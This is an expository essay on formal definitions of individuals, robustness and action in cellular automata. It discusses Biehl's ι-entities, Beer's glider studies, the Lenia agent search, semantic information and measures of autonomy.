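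The *disintegration theorem*, which Biehl and colleagues regard as their main result, establishes that in the divisions that remain, every part with more than one slot is an ι-entity. Conversely, every ι-entity in the history is a part of at least one remaining division. Both results hold for any finite system of this kind.

If a part of a remaining division were not an ι-entity, we could cut that part in a way that scores 0 or less. This would give a finer division of the history with an equal or lower score, so the original division would have been discarded. Conversely, every ι-entity belongs to a division that remains, namely the one that cuts everything else in the history into single slots. The only way to make that division finer is to cut the entity, which always raises the score.

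The theorem means that the patterns that hold together are also the pieces into which a history divides most naturally. This agreement between two ways of defining entities is some reassurance that ι isn't arbitrary, but it isn't independent evidence because both use the same score.

Biehl also interprets the scores as lengths of descriptions. The best code gives an event of probability $p$ a description of $-\log_2 p$ bits, so common events get short descriptions. A history of the two cells has probability 1/4 and takes 2 bits. Describing each cell's history separately takes 1 bit each, or 2 bits in total, while describing all six slots separately takes 6 bits. The specific local integration of a division is the number of extra bits needed to describe the parts separately. An ι-entity is therefore a pattern that takes fewer bits to describe as a whole than in parts, however we divide it.

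The lowest-scoring divisions give the shortest description of a history in terms of parts that we treat as independent. Biehl speculates that people may have divided up their own history this way. We need to talk about what actually happened more often than about what might have happened, and treating the world as many separate parts lets us learn about it faster.

But a code that suits one history can be inefficient for others, and anyone predicting what will happen has to allow for all of them. Biehl and colleagues acknowledge that they know of no problem to which ι-entities are the solution. By comparison, the maximum mutual information between the two ends of a communication channel measures how much information the channel can carry. Without a result of this kind, they write, ι-entities could be "artefacts of an ill-conceived conceptual approach".

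### Adding a little noise

The entities in the constant chain have parts in time but not in space, they never move from one cell to another, and they differ between histories only in value. Biehl and colleagues therefore tried a second system, the same chain with some noise added. At each step, the pair of cells keeps its present state with probability 0.97 and changes to each of the other three states with probability 0.01. Because the noise acts on the pair, the two cells are no longer quite independent. Both change at the same step 1% of the time, although each changes only 2% of the time.

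All 64 histories are now possible. In the four most probable ones, nothing changes. The entities from the constant chain are still there in these histories, and Biehl and colleagues report that they are more than ten times as integrated as any of the new ones. Applying the formula to some patterns in which every cell is white gives these values:

| Slots in the pattern | ι without noise | ι with noise |
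|---|---|---|
| Cell 1 at times 0, 1 and 2 | 1 | 0.97 |
| Cell 1 at times 0 and 1 | 1 | 0.97 |
| Cell 1 at times 0 and 2 | 1 | 0.94 |
| Both cells at all three times | 0 | 0.029 |
| Both cells at time 0, cell 1 at time 1, cell 2 at time 2 | 0 | 0.014 |

With noise, the ι-entities meet all three criteria. Some extend across both cells, as in the last two rows of the table. The pattern in the last row also occupies different cells at different times. The entities now vary in extent, too. Suppose cell 1 changes from white to black between times 0 and 1 and then stays black. Its full history scores −4.6 bits and is not an entity, but its colours at times 1 and 2 still form one, with a boundary where the colour changed.

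The criteria require only that a definition allow such entities, so meeting them here is a weak achievement. In the last row of the table, the pattern leaves out cell 2 at one moment and cell 1 at the next. This is a poor example of movement, because nothing moves from cell 1 to cell 2. According to Biehl and colleagues, entities must be able to switch between cells to represent motion or metabolism. Their results show that ι allows this switching, but not that it tracks anything that moves.

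It is also odd that both cells together are now an entity. They qualify because they are very slightly more likely to stay the same together than if they were independent, and the test requires only that ι be above 0.

The same problem affects Biehl's example of the leg and the tree trunk. He concedes that a monkey's leg somewhere in the universe may slightly raise the probability of a tree trunk, but says that it raises the probability of the rest of the monkey much more. The formula doesn't use this difference. If the leg raises the probability of the trunk at all, the two together will probably pass the test, because every other way of dividing them cuts through the leg or the trunk, each of which holds together better than the pair.

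One could require ι to be above some positive threshold instead of above 0. But any threshold would need a justification, and common things would tend to fall below it. Suppose that a cell in the constant chain starts white 99% of the time and black otherwise. The two colours persist equally well and differ only in how often they occur. Yet the history in which the cell stays white has an ι of only 0.0145 bits, about the same as the spurious "moving" pattern, while the history in which it stays black has 6.6 bits.

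### The choice of starting states

The values of ι depend on the probabilities of the starting states as well as on the laws. If both cells in the constant chain are certain to start white, then every pattern that occurs has probability 1, and so do all its parts. Every score is $\log_2 1 = 0$, so there are no ι-entities, even though each cell still keeps its colour forever, as before.

The same happens in any deterministic system with a known starting state, including the Game of Life. Krakauer and colleagues' measure of autonomy has a similar weakness, since it assigns no autonomy to a cell that is black in every history. Noise helps only a little. If the noisy pair is certain to start white, the pattern in which cell 1 is white at times 1 and 2 has an ι of about 0.03 bits, down from 0.97.

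Changing the starting probabilities can also create entities. Suppose that the two constant cells always start with the same colour, either both white or both black. Their joint history then has probability 1/2, while the product of their separate probabilities is 1/4, so together they form an entity with an ι of 1 bit, even though they still never influence each other. Similarly, a newspaper on one doorstep makes a copy next door more probable because both came from the same press, but few people would call the two copies one thing. ι measures whether parts occur together, and a shared cause can make them do so without any later connection between them.

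Biehl makes all starting states equally likely in both examples, so that every history the dynamics allow is included. This convention is reasonable, but it is a choice, and it affects which patterns count as entities. In the Game of Life, it makes each cell at time 0 independently alive or dead with equal probability. The arrangement of a glider at time 0 then has an ι of 0, and can belong to an entity only if the pattern also includes later moments. For a model of the biosphere, a random arrangement of matter would be a strange starting point, and nobody knows what the right probabilities would be.

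Another difficulty is that an ι-entity cannot include a slot whose value is independent of all the others, because separating that slot from the rest gives a score of 0. An animal's body presumably contains many irrelevant details like this, such as the exact jiggling of a molecule that affects nothing else. A pattern that specifies everything inside the animal's skin would then fail the test. To represent the animal as an ι-entity, we would have to leave these details unspecified, so the entity would be full of tiny holes.

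This doesn't break the non-preclusion rule outright, because a pattern with holes may still represent an animal well. But many ways of choosing which details to leave out may be equally good, and each would give a slightly different entity in nearly the same place.

### What it would take to test a glider

The obvious test is whether a glider is an ι-entity, and nobody could carry it out by brute force. The number of ways to divide a set grows as the Bell numbers:

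| Slots | Divisions |
|---|---|
| 6 | 203 |
| 10 | 115,975 |
| 15 | about 1.4 billion |
| 22 | about 4.5 million billion |

Beer's version of a glider, including its layer of dead cells, has 22 cells at a single moment, and a useful test would have to cover several moments.

With the disintegration theorem, we need to divide only complete histories instead of every pattern. By Biehl's formulas, this reduces the number of scores for six two-valued slots from 27,508 to 12,992. But the number still grows faster than exponentially as slots are added, and we also have to work out which divisions to discard.

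Storing the probabilities is another obstacle. A seven-by-seven grid over three time steps has 147 slots, and Biehl and colleagues estimate that storing a probability for every way of filling them would take about $10^{30}$ petabytes. That figure is far too high for the Game of Life, where the starting grid determines the other two. Only $2^{49}$ histories are possible, about 560 trillion, and their probabilities would fit in a few petabytes. The number of divisions is a harder problem. Biehl and colleagues doubt that even clever methods will allow exact calculations for systems of a reasonable size, and expect more from mathematical proofs.

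Biehl and colleagues present pictures of two gliders colliding in a one-dimensional automaton, with the possible entities marked. They say they drew these by hand as illustrations rather than deriving them from ι. They also say that ι could in principle distinguish between a glider that absorbs another and two gliders that produce a third, but that they haven't been able to show that it does.

An approximation would help, but the one that Biehl and colleagues used in 2016 is unsuitable because it considers only the division into single slots. In the constant chain, it gives each cell's history 2 bits and both histories together 4 bits, so two unrelated cells appear to make a better entity than either does alone. Biehl and colleagues call this approximation crude, but in 2016 they relied on it to claim that the measure allows entities to move and to vary between histories. The noisy chain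 is the first support for this claim that uses ι itself.

### Two related measures

Biehl took the idea of searching for the weakest division from integrated information theory, the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's theory of consciousness. Integrated information theory also applies to systems of several variables that change step by step. The integration of a group of variables in a particular state is the lowest value found across the possible ways of dividing the connections to their causes and effects. The most integrated groups are called complexes and are sometimes described as entities.

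The theory scores states at one moment, so, like the filters of Shalizi and colleagues, it doesn't identify which complex at the next moment is the same one. A possible remedy, which Hoel and colleagues proposed in 2013, is to combine variables from several moments into larger ones before looking for complexes. But these combinations are the same in every history. If one of them joins cell 1 at time 1 to cell 2 at time 2, an entity can move from cell 1 to cell 2, but no entity in any history can consist of just cell 1 at both times. ι avoids this restriction because it scores each pattern separately.

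Biehl considers Balduzzi's 2011 method the closest to his own. Balduzzi starts from one history of a system, such as a run of a cellular automaton, and groups the slots into units that can extend across space and time. He then looks for the grouping that best describes the history. As with ι, each unit must do better than the smaller pieces it could be divided into.

In Balduzzi's method, whether a pattern counts as a unit depends on its connections to other units, so the same pattern can be a unit in one history and not in another. Biehl's ι depends only on the relations between a pattern's own parts, so an ι-entity is an entity in every history where it occurs. This makes it simpler to say what the entities are, but it also means that nothing outside a pattern can affect whether it counts, even when two gliders collide and the surroundings might seem relevant to which one survived.

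Balduzzi's method also selects a single best grouping. Biehl notes that he could do something similar by keeping only the divisions of a history with the lowest score, although he hasn't investigated this. In the constant chain, this would remove the gaps and the overlapping shorter entities, because the only remaining division with a score of 0 consists of the two cells' full histories.

However, a little noise would change this result. In the noisy chain, if neither cell ever changes, dividing the history into its two cells scores 0.029 bits, and leaving it whole scores 0. The lowest score wins, so the method would yield one entity covering the entire system. Since an agent must be strictly smaller than its system, this history would contain no candidates for agents. A selection rule that can merge two entities because of such a weak correlation is not yet reliable enough to use.

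ι was never meant to identify agents by itself, though a rule for reducing the number of entities would still be useful. Soap bubbles and cells that stay white both pass the test. Biehl and Polani list ι as one possible way to choose an entity set, alongside Beer's organisational closure. Their definitions of action and perception apply to any entity set, so they can still hold if ι turns out to be the wrong measure.

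## Must an entity survive changes in its surroundings?

A pattern's complete local integration doesn't depend on its surroundings, but an organism's survival does. A cat is still the same cat after walking through rain, but it can't live at the bottom of a lake. Counterfactual robustness is an entity's capacity to persist in histories where something has disturbed its surroundings or its own state.

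Surviving changes in the surroundings is easy to confuse with counterfactual variation, which requires only that different histories contain different entities. Gliders meet that requirement, and would still meet it if a single live cell nearby always destroyed them.

Robustness doesn't imply variation either. In the perception-action loop, the agent's variable $M_t$ exists in every history, so no disturbance can remove it. A carelessly stated robustness criterion would therefore favour fixed sets of variables, which the example of gliders gave us reason to reject.

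Disturbing an entity's own state can be just as destructive as disturbing its surroundings. If we kill the one live cell in the top row of a glider, the other four turn into a motionless ring of six live cells within three steps. A block, by contrast, recovers from the loss of any one of its four cells at the next step, because the empty corner has exactly three live neighbours.

Stating this for patterns takes some care. A pattern has fixed values in fixed places, so a glider that changes course is strictly a different pattern from the one it would otherwise have been. The two patterns share only their past. We can therefore ask how often a given past continues. Write $y_{\leq t}$ for an entity up to time $t$, $d$ for a disturbance at that time, and $w(d)$ for the weight we give it, with all the weights adding up to 1. The entity's robustness over the next $\tau$ steps is then

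$$R_\tau(y_{\leq t}) = \sum_d w(d)\,\Pr\big(\text{some entity continues } y_{\leq t} \text{ until } t+\tau \mid d\big).$$

To calculate how robust an entity is, we need a list of disturbances, a weight for each, a length of time, and a rule for when a later thing counts as a continuation of an earlier one. The result depends on all four, whether or not the researchers state them.

### Every surrounding that a glider can meet

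*The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life* (Beer, 2014) tests a glider against every possible arrangement of the cells immediately around it. Beer counts 22 cells as the glider. The 24 cells surrounding these can each be live or dead, which gives $2^{24} = 16{,}777{,}216$ surroundings. An undisturbed glider alternates between two basic shapes, which Beer calls the wedge and the rocket. He places each shape in each of the surroundings, leaves the rest of the grid empty, and checks whether there is still a glider one step later.

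The wedge survives in 72,440 surroundings and the rocket in 22,496, which means that 99.57% of surroundings destroy the wedge and 99.87% destroy the rocket. Both survive in only 1,148.

Beer then grouped the survivable surroundings by their effect. Two surroundings belong to the same class if they turn the same glider configuration into the same next one. There are six classes, which he labels with colours:

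| Shape | Class | Surroundings | What the glider does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wedge | Black | 8,320 | Continues as it would in an empty grid |
| Wedge | Blue | 21,112 | Keeps its direction but stays a wedge |
| Wedge | Brown | 8,192 | Reverses direction |
| Wedge | Orange | 34,816 | Reverses direction, in the mirror-image shape |
| Rocket | Grey | 15,456 | Continues as it would in an empty grid |
| Rocket | Green | 7,040 | Turns through a right angle |

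The classes follow from Conway's rule. In the brown class, for example, one dead cell has to stay dead although it has three live neighbours within the glider, which would normally bring it alive. The one surrounding cell it touches must therefore be live too, raising the count to four. Similar reasoning shows that six other surrounding cells must be dead, another six can form only four patterns, and the remaining eleven can be either live or dead. This gives $2^{11} \times 4 = 8{,}192$ surroundings.

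Beer uses the term "cognitive domain" for the set of interactions that a glider can survive. The term comes from Maturana and Varela, who apply the word "cognitive" to any interaction that a living system can undergo without losing its identity. Beer admits that this usage is controversial and that "domain of interactions" would be more neutral.

Surviving one step is much easier than surviving several. Beer let the wedge and its surroundings evolve together on an otherwise empty grid. Of the 72,440 surroundings in which the wedge survived one step, it survived a second step in 4,458 and more than ten steps in 2,241. Those 2,241 are about one in 7,500 of all the surroundings he tried.

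He also found that two gliders on an otherwise empty grid can touch and both survive, but neither can change the other's course. A glider changes course only if there are live cells in at least two separate places around it, and another glider can touch it in only one.

These figures weight every surrounding equally, which makes the glider look extremely fragile. Equal weighting assumes that each nearby cell is live half the time, but a Game of Life grid soon becomes much emptier than that. If each nearby cell were live with probability 1%, independently of the others, all 24 would be dead about 79% of the time. The glider can therefore be fragile or fairly safe, depending on how the surroundings are weighted.

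### Searching for tougher patterns

Beer could check every case because the glider is small. If we include the next ring of cells, there are $2^{56}$ possible surroundings. In larger systems, researchers have to choose a sample of disturbances.

Hamon, Etcheverry and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering Sensorimotor Agency in Cellular Automata using Diversity Search*, did this in Lenia, a family of cellular automata in which a cell can have any value from 0 to 1. At each step, a cell changes according to

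$$a_x^{t+1} = \Big[\,a_x^t + \tfrac{1}{T}\sum_k G_k\big((K_k * a^t)_x\big)\Big]_0^1 .$$

Here $a_x^t$ is the value of cell $x$ at time $t$, and $K_k$ is a set of weights for adding up the values of the cells around it. The growth function $G_k$ turns this sum into an increase or a decrease, $T$ controls the size of the change, and the brackets limit the result to the range from 0 to 1. Hamon and colleagues used ten such pairs of weights and growth functions, with a total of 132 adjustable numbers.

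Many settings of Lenia produce patterns that vanish or spread without limit. Researchers had found moving patterns by hand, but these often died when they hit something. Hamon and colleagues wanted ones that could survive collisions, so they added obstacles in a separate layer of cells. The rule removes any matter that enters an obstacle. A pattern can detect an obstacle only through the damage to its own shape, which Hamon and colleagues compare to touch rather than sight.

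Their search adjusts both the rule and the starting arrangement, a square of 40 by 40 cells:

1. Try 40 random settings and record where the centre of each pattern ends up after 50 steps.
2. Choose a target position, usually a little beyond the places that earlier patterns have reached.
3. Take the earlier setting whose pattern came closest to the target, and in four rounds out of five change it at random.
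4. Improve the setting by gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small changes that bring the final state closer to a compact disc at the target.
5. Test the result with 20 arrangements of obstacles, save it, and return to step 2, for 120 rounds in total.

The left half of the grid has no obstacles, and the right half has eight in random places. Patterns therefore learn to move first and meet obstacles only when their targets are further away.

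Hamon and colleagues then tested whether each setting had produced an individual by running it for 2,000 steps. Some matter had to remain, but its total amount, the sum of all cell values, had to stay below 6,400, about a tenth of the grid. The average amount could not change by more than a factor of two between the first and last 500 steps. All the matter also had to hold together, with no clump too far from the others to influence them. A pattern counted as moving if its centre got more than 100 cells from its starting point within the first 1,000 steps.

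One study ran each moving pattern 50 times among 24 obstacles, one of which was placed in its path. It defined a pattern's robustness as the share of runs in which the pattern still passed the test for an individual at the end, and called a moving pattern a "sensorimotor agent" if its robustness was above 0.95.

They repeated the whole search ten times and compared it with random settings, using about the same number of simulations:

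| | Guided search | Random search |
|---|---|---|
| Simulations | about 117,000 | 117,000 |
| Moving patterns | 486 | 30 |
| Moving patterns with robustness above 0.95 | 261 | 20 |

The guided search found 13 times as many robust moving patterns as random search, but a smaller share of its moving patterns were robust (54%, compared with 67%). Its clearer advantage was speed. Its ten best patterns moved at an average of 1.9 cells per step, compared with 0.5 for random search and 0.3 for patterns that people had found by hand. A slow pattern has fewer collisions in 2,000 steps, so two patterns with equal scores may not be equally tough.

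Nine of the ten searches found at least one robust moving pattern, but two of them produced 183 of the 261 patterns.

The best evidence that the training made patterns robust comes from a version of the search without obstacles. It produced faster patterns, but they survived obstacles, especially moving ones, much less often. They still survived less often when Hamon and colleagues compared patterns of similar speed.

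Hamon and colleagues also tested the patterns against disturbances that were not part of the training. The ten best patterns nearly always survived among 48 obstacles, and they kept their shape when only a random selection of cells updated at each step. Most also worked at different sizes, although some died when reduced to 15% of the original scale. Enough random noise destroyed the patterns, and fast-moving obstacles often did too. When several copies of a pattern shared one grid, some stayed separate, although each had been trained alone.

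### What the working tests take for granted

These experiments show that a uniform local rule can produce moving patterns that recover from a wide range of damage. They don't define an individual, because the tests rely on features of the experiment that a definition would have to replace.

The test for an individual treats all the matter in the layer as part of the pattern, which works when there is only one pattern on an empty background. It would treat two patterns as one if they were close enough to influence each other, and reject both if they were far apart. It would also count successful reproduction as failure if the offspring drifted away. Such a case is plausible, since Hamon and colleagues saw collisions between two patterns produce a third.

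The test also has no rule for whether a pattern remains the same entity over time. A pattern could pass even if it broke up and its remains formed a compact blob of a different shape. A moving pattern that got stuck could also pass, because the obstacle test doesn't require it to keep moving.

The measurements don't fully support the name "sensorimotor agent". The patterns do change direction when obstacles damage them, and one also turned when Hamon and colleagues deleted part of it by hand. But the classification uses only movement and survival, and doesn't identify anything as a perception or an action. Hamon and colleagues describe their tests as proxies and some of their analyses as subjective. They mention the measures of Krakauer and colleagues and of Biehl and colleagues as possible replacements, but say these are hard to apply in practice.

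### Survival that depends on information

Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, propose a test of how much a system's survival depends on the information it has about its environment. A rock fails this test, though it could pass many other tests of survival.

A system has information about its environment, in the statistical sense, if their states are correlated. Kolchinsky and Wolpert call the part of this information that helps the system continue to exist *semantic information*. They identify it by scrambling the correlations and checking whether the system survives less well.

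If we swap rocks between fields, they are no more likely to have turned to dust a year later. If we move hurricanes to other patches of warm ocean under cool air, they are about as strong an hour later as they would have been otherwise. But suppose some birds remember where they hid food in a forest. If we move them to random places, they can't find the food, and more of them die within the year. Of the three, only the birds depend on a match between their state and their surroundings.

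In the formal version, $X_0$ is the state of the system at the start, $Y_0$ is the state of the environment, and $p(x_0,y_0)$ gives the probability of each combination. Scrambling replaces these probabilities with

$$\hat p(x_0,y_0) = p(x_0)\,p(y_0),$$

so the system and the environment are each in the same states as often as before, but no longer match. The laws stay the same. After a time $\tau$, we compare the system's viability, which measures how far it still exists, in the two cases:

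$$\Delta V = V(p_{X_\tau}) - V(\hat p_{X_\tau}), \qquad V(p_{X_\tau}) = \sum_x p_{X_\tau}(x)\log_2 p_{X_\tau}(x).$$

$V$ is the negative of the entropy, so viability is high when the system is likely to be in one of a few states. Kolchinsky and Wolpert choose this measure partly because an organism can be alive in only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of its matter. If the system's probability is spread over too many arrangements, most of it must fall on those in which the organism is dead.

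In one illustration of the method, a simulated agent starts in the middle of a row of five places. Food is equally likely to be in any of them, and the agent stores the food's location. It moves towards the food and eats it once it is at most one place away. If it goes too long without food, it enters a "death" state of very high entropy. After scrambling, the agent heads for a random place, and by these rules it would miss the food 24% of the time. This reduces viability after five steps by about 22.1 bits.

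The agent starts with $\log_2 5 \approx 2.32$ bits of information, but it doesn't need all of it, because it can eat at once if the food is in any of the three middle places. Kolchinsky and Wolpert define the amount of semantic information as the smallest amount of information that keeps viability at its original level. Here the agent only has to distinguish "far left", "far right" and "within reach", with probabilities 1/5, 1/5 and 3/5, which takes about 1.37 bits.

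The bird has more semantic information than the rock because it is less robust when we move both to new places. So a high score on this measure can mean that a system is easy to harm. A glider that starts in random surroundings has none of this stored information, because its state is already independent of the surroundings and scrambling changes nothing.

Some organisms rely on what they detect as they go. A bacterium may start out with no information about where food is and then repeatedly sense the direction in which it is more concentrated. For these cases, Kolchinsky and Wolpert leave the starting probabilities alone and scramble the influence of the environment on the system at each step. They measure this influence by

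$$I(X_{t+1};Y_t \mid X_t),$$

which is the quantity that Krakauer and colleagues call non-closure. Krakauer and colleagues treat a low value as a sign of a good boundary, but a bacterium that senses food needs it to be above zero. A search for boundaries that simply minimised it would favour things that sense nothing.

### Who decides what counts as survival?

Anyone using Kolchinsky and Wolpert's measure has to divide the world into a system and an environment, and choose a length of time, the starting probabilities and a measure of viability. The division doesn't change, so the system is a fixed set of variables, which causes difficulties for gliders. Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest searching for the division, time and starting probabilities that give the most semantic information, but they leave this search to future work. They also propose that a system is an autonomous agent to the extent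 that it has a large amount of semantic information.

Low entropy is also a doubtful measure of survival. Proponents of the measure acknowledge that a rhinoceros and a human both have low entropy, so it wouldn't necessarily show whether a system had kept its identity. In a more extreme case from the Game of Life, a group of cells that is certain to end up dead has zero entropy and therefore maximum viability, even if a glider used to be there.

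Another measure is the probability that the system is in a "viability set", the set of states in which it can still maintain itself. This avoids the problem, but someone has to specify the set, and nobody knows how to do this precisely for a real bacterium.

In *Deriving The Intrinsic Viability Constraint of an Emergent Individual from First Principles*, Beer, McShaffrey and Gaul (2024) distinguish between limits on survival that a researcher imposes, such as declaring a model cell dead when some chemical runs low, and those that follow from how the entity works. They derived a glider's limits from its closed organisation, which they describe as a network of 352 processes and 5,912 links.

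From this network they worked out which arrangements of a glider and the two rings of cells around it, 78 cells in all, still contain a glider at the next step. Only about one in 790 of these arrangements does. They included the outer ring because a moving glider enters cells whose next values depend on that ring. They also found that survival depends on different cells from one transition to the next, including cells outside the glider.

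This removes one arbitrary choice, since nobody has to decide how much damage is fatal. But the researchers still decided what a glider is. As in Beer's earlier study, the entity has to be defined before its robustness can be derived, so robustness can't be used to define it.

### Should a definition require robustness?

Known agents survive disturbances, so by Biehl's non-preclusion argument a definition has to allow an entity with the same past to continue in histories with different surroundings. This excludes very few definitions, but it does exclude one that treats each complete history of a system as a single entity, because any change would then produce a different entity from the start.

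Requiring every entity to be robust could exclude some agents. A fish dies within minutes out of water, but it is still an agent while it is swimming. There is also no obvious threshold for robustness, because an entity's score depends on how we weight its possible surroundings. If we gave equal weight to every possible arrangement of the matter around a person, almost none would contain breathable air, so humans would score close to zero and be excluded. If we considered only ordinary surroundings, nearly everything that lasts would pass.

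A high robustness score isn't evidence of agency by itself. Rocks survive most weather, and in the Game of Life a block recovers from the loss of any one live cell, while a glider does not. It is more useful to treat robustness as a matter of degree and to report it with the disturbances, their weights and the length of time used to measure it.

How an entity survives may matter more than how often it survives. When the current changes, a rock on the riverbed stays where it is, while a bacterium may swim in a new direction. Both survive, but we need a definition of action to explain why only the bacterium has done something.

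## What can count as an action when the laws fix everything?

The criteria for entities can't explain why a bacterium acts and a rock doesn't, because they treat an entity as a finished pattern. If a pattern describes a bacterium that turned left at noon, the turn is part of the pattern. A bacterium that turned right would be a different pattern, so the first one never had an alternative.

Biehl starts from the common philosophical idea that actions are events individuals make happen, not events that merely happen to them. Taken literally, this rules out actions in a Markov chain, because the transition matrix already fixes the probability of every transition and a pattern within the chain can't change it. He therefore asks what makes some events look like actions. Many philosophers also require an action to serve a purpose, but Biehl treats goals as a separate condition on agents.

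### Lightning and brains

In the ancient world, many people thought lightning was a deliberate act of Zeus to punish humans. The Roman poet Lucretius criticised such explanations in the first century BCE. Today we explain lightning by electricity, and hardly anyone thinks it more special than an apple falling to the ground. Biehl notes that the mechanism of lightning was hard to understand and to observe.

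He thinks brains are in a similar position now. They are the most complex things we know of, and we can't easily see inside them. He believes that if we could keep track of everything in a brain, its behaviour would look like the falling apple's too. We understand a sunrise well enough to predict it, so we don't call it an action.

On this account, whether something is an action depends on the observer. Biehl and Polani avoid this by looking for events that no observer inside the system could predict. An observer is also part of the system, so anything it knows about an entity must be stored somewhere in the entity's surroundings. If the surroundings are in the same state in two histories, no observer there can tell which history it is in, even if it could earlier. If the entity then does different things in the two histories, no observer outside it could have predicted which. Events that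 only some observers fail to predict can still look like actions to those observers.

### Another entity in the same place

The formal definition compares an entity $x_A$ in a history $x_V$ with another entity $y_B$. Both must exist at times $t$ and $t+1$. Write $V_t \setminus A_t$ for all the slots at time $t$ that $x_A$ does not occupy, which make up its environment at that time. Then $x_A$ performs an action at time $t$ if there is a $y_B$ that meets four conditions:

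1. $y_B$ occurs in a different history $y_V$, and both histories have a probability above zero.
2. The two entities occupy the same variables at time $t$: $B_t = A_t$.
3. Their environments at time $t$ are identical: $x_{V_t\setminus A_t} = y_{V_t\setminus A_t}$.
4. They differ at the next step: $x_{A_{t+1}} \neq y_{B_{t+1}}$.

The action is $x_{A_{t+1}}$, the entity's whole time-slice at the next step. Biehl calls $y_B$ a co-action entity and its next time-slice a co-action. The conditions are symmetric, so $y_B$ also acts in its own history.

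Biehl calls an action a value action if the two entities occupy the same variables at $t+1$ with different values, and an extent action if they occupy different variables. A thermostat that switches from "off" to "on" would perform a value action, while an animal that steps to the left when it might have stepped to the right would perform an extent action. In the perception-action loop, the agent always occupies the same variables, so only value actions are possible.

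Two gliders from the Game of Life give a more exact example. A glider heading down and to the right can fill the same 22 cells as one heading up and to the right, counting the layer of dead cells around each. If the rest of the grid is empty, both gliders have the same surroundings. One step later they occupy different cells, so each has performed an extent action. Every configuration of a glider has a partner like this, so a glider alone on a grid acts at every step.

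Under the same way of counting cells, a block never acts, because no other arrangement of live cells has the block's outline of 16 cells. This result seems right, but the reason is odd because it depends on which shapes happen to share an outline. Whether a pattern acts also depends on whether its dead cells count as part of it. If only live cells belonged to a glider, two gliders in the same cells would be identical. If their surroundings were also identical, Conway's rule would give them the same future, so the lone glider would no longer act.

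Nobody has ever experienced two histories, but Biehl argues that a definition comparing them is still relevant to actions as we know them, because anyone who models the world has to take both into account. For example, a person facing an animal that may go left or right can't tell from the surroundings which way it will go, and should be prepared for either.

The definition doesn't quite match the story about lightning. People stopped regarding lightning as an action when they understood it, but the definition doesn't depend on what anyone understands. If clouds are entities, a thundercloud would still act as long as its exact distribution of charge left no trace in its surroundings, however much physics the observers knew. And if the surroundings contained a complete record of someone's brain, that person's behaviour might not count as action, even if nobody could read the record.

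### Not being determined by the environment

For the perception-action loop, this kind of action corresponds to a quantity that researchers already used. Nils Bertschinger and colleagues proposed a measure of a system's autonomy in *Autonomy* (2008). One part of it is non-heteronomy, which means that the environment doesn't determine what the system does next. With $M_t$ for the agent's state and $E_t$ for the environment's, the condition is

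$$H(M_{t+1}\mid E_t) > 0.$$

Someone who knows the present state of the environment must still be uncertain about the agent's next state.

Biehl proves that this holds at time $t$ exactly when some entity in the loop acts at time $t$. Suppose that two histories of the agent are co-actions. They share an environment state $e_t$ but have different next states, $m_{t+1}$ and $\bar m_{t+1}$. Both histories are possible, so $e_t$ has positive probability, and so does each of the two next states given $e_t$. Now write out the entropy:

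$$H(M_{t+1}\mid E_t) = -\sum_{e} p(e) \sum_{m} p(m\mid e)\log_2 p(m\mid e).$$

No term in this sum is negative, and the terms for $m_{t+1}$ and $\bar m_{t+1}$ are positive because each state has a probability strictly between 0 and 1 given $e_t$, so the total is above zero. Conversely, if the entropy is above zero, at least one environment state must allow two different next states, and the histories that contain them are co-actions.

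If $n$ next states are possible, including the one that occurs, the entropy is at most $\log_2 n$. Biehl describes individual actions as building blocks of non-heteronomy. The entropy is an average over all histories, whereas an action belongs to a particular entity at a particular moment of one history. His definition of actions also covers extent actions, for which he has no corresponding measure of information.

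Bertschinger and colleagues' other requirement is self-determination: the agent's present state should determine its next one to some degree. Their measure combines both requirements:

$$I(M_{t+1};M_t\mid E_t) = H(M_{t+1}\mid E_t) - H(M_{t+1}\mid M_t,E_t).$$

This is the quantity $A$ that Krakauer and colleagues later used for organisms. It is the uncertainty about the agent's next state when we know the environment, minus the uncertainty that remains when we also know the agent. Biehl's definition of action covers only the first uncertainty. If a new die roll set the agent's state each time, the agent would have maximal non-heteronomy but no self-determination.

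The table gives the values for a one-bit agent and a one-bit environment. Each bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the two bits are independent except in the last row.

| How the agent's next bit arises | $H(M_{t+1}\mid E_t)$ | $H(M_{t+1}\mid M_t,E_t)$ | Autonomy | Does it act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It stays the same | 1 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| It copies the environment's bit | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
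| It is a new coin toss | 1 | 1 | 0 | yes |
| It stays the same, and the environment holds an exact copy | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |

The last row shows a problem with judging an agent by what can be inferred from its environment. Suppose the agent's bit never changes and the environment copies it at every step. The agent acts at time 0, because the environment has no copy yet. From time 1 onwards the environment matches the agent, so no alternative fits the same environment and the agent never acts again. Under this criterion, an agent that completely controls its environment acts only once, even though an agent that affects nothing acts at every step.

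Bertschinger and colleagues recognised this difficulty for their own measure. When a system has full control over its environment, they recommend ignoring the environment and using $I(M_{t+1};M_t)$, which is 1 bit in this example. When influence runs both ways, correlations alone don't show which side caused what, so the group offers a causal version of the measure for systems whose interactions are known. This version can't separate the two sides' contributions when they produce an effect only in combination. Biehl's definition has no similar correction.

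The result changes again if the environment's copy of the agent's bit is wrong one time in a hundred. Both values of the bit are then possible for the same state of the environment, so the agent acts at every step. The entropy is only about 0.08 bits, but the four conditions require an alternative to be possible, however improbable.

### A memory bit that does nothing

The agent in the first row of the table qualifies by staying the same, as does cell 1 in Biehl's chain of two constant cells. In one possible history both cells are white, and in another cell 1 is black and cell 2 is white. In each history, cell 1's colour at all three times forms an ι-entity, and both entities occupy the same variable. Their surroundings, cell 2, are identical, but at the next step cell 1 is white in one history and black in the other. All four conditions hold, so cell 1 acts at every step that has a successor.

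By this standard, a letter in a sealed envelope acts at every moment by keeping its text, as long as nothing outside the envelope reveals that text. Biehl and Polani write that they require more of an action than an entity's mere continuation, which they take to be all that Beer requires in his account of the glider. But the static bit only continues, and in this case they add only the condition that a different bit could have continued in its place.

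Biehl accepts the result. He calls his definition deliberately weak and finds it unsurprising that these cells act, since they determine their own future and are independent of everything else. The measure of Bertschinger and colleagues doesn't exclude them either, since each cell scores its full 1 bit. Bertschinger's research report *Autonomy* (2009) describes a close relationship between autonomy and memory. *Measuring autonomy and emergence via Granger causality* (2010) proposes a measure that also rewards memory, because it is based on how much a variable's own past improves predictions of its future beyond what its environment provides. *Proto-Cognitive Bases of Agency* (2025), a preprint, calls the two requirements "under-determination" and "self-determination" and tries out measures of them in the Game of Life.

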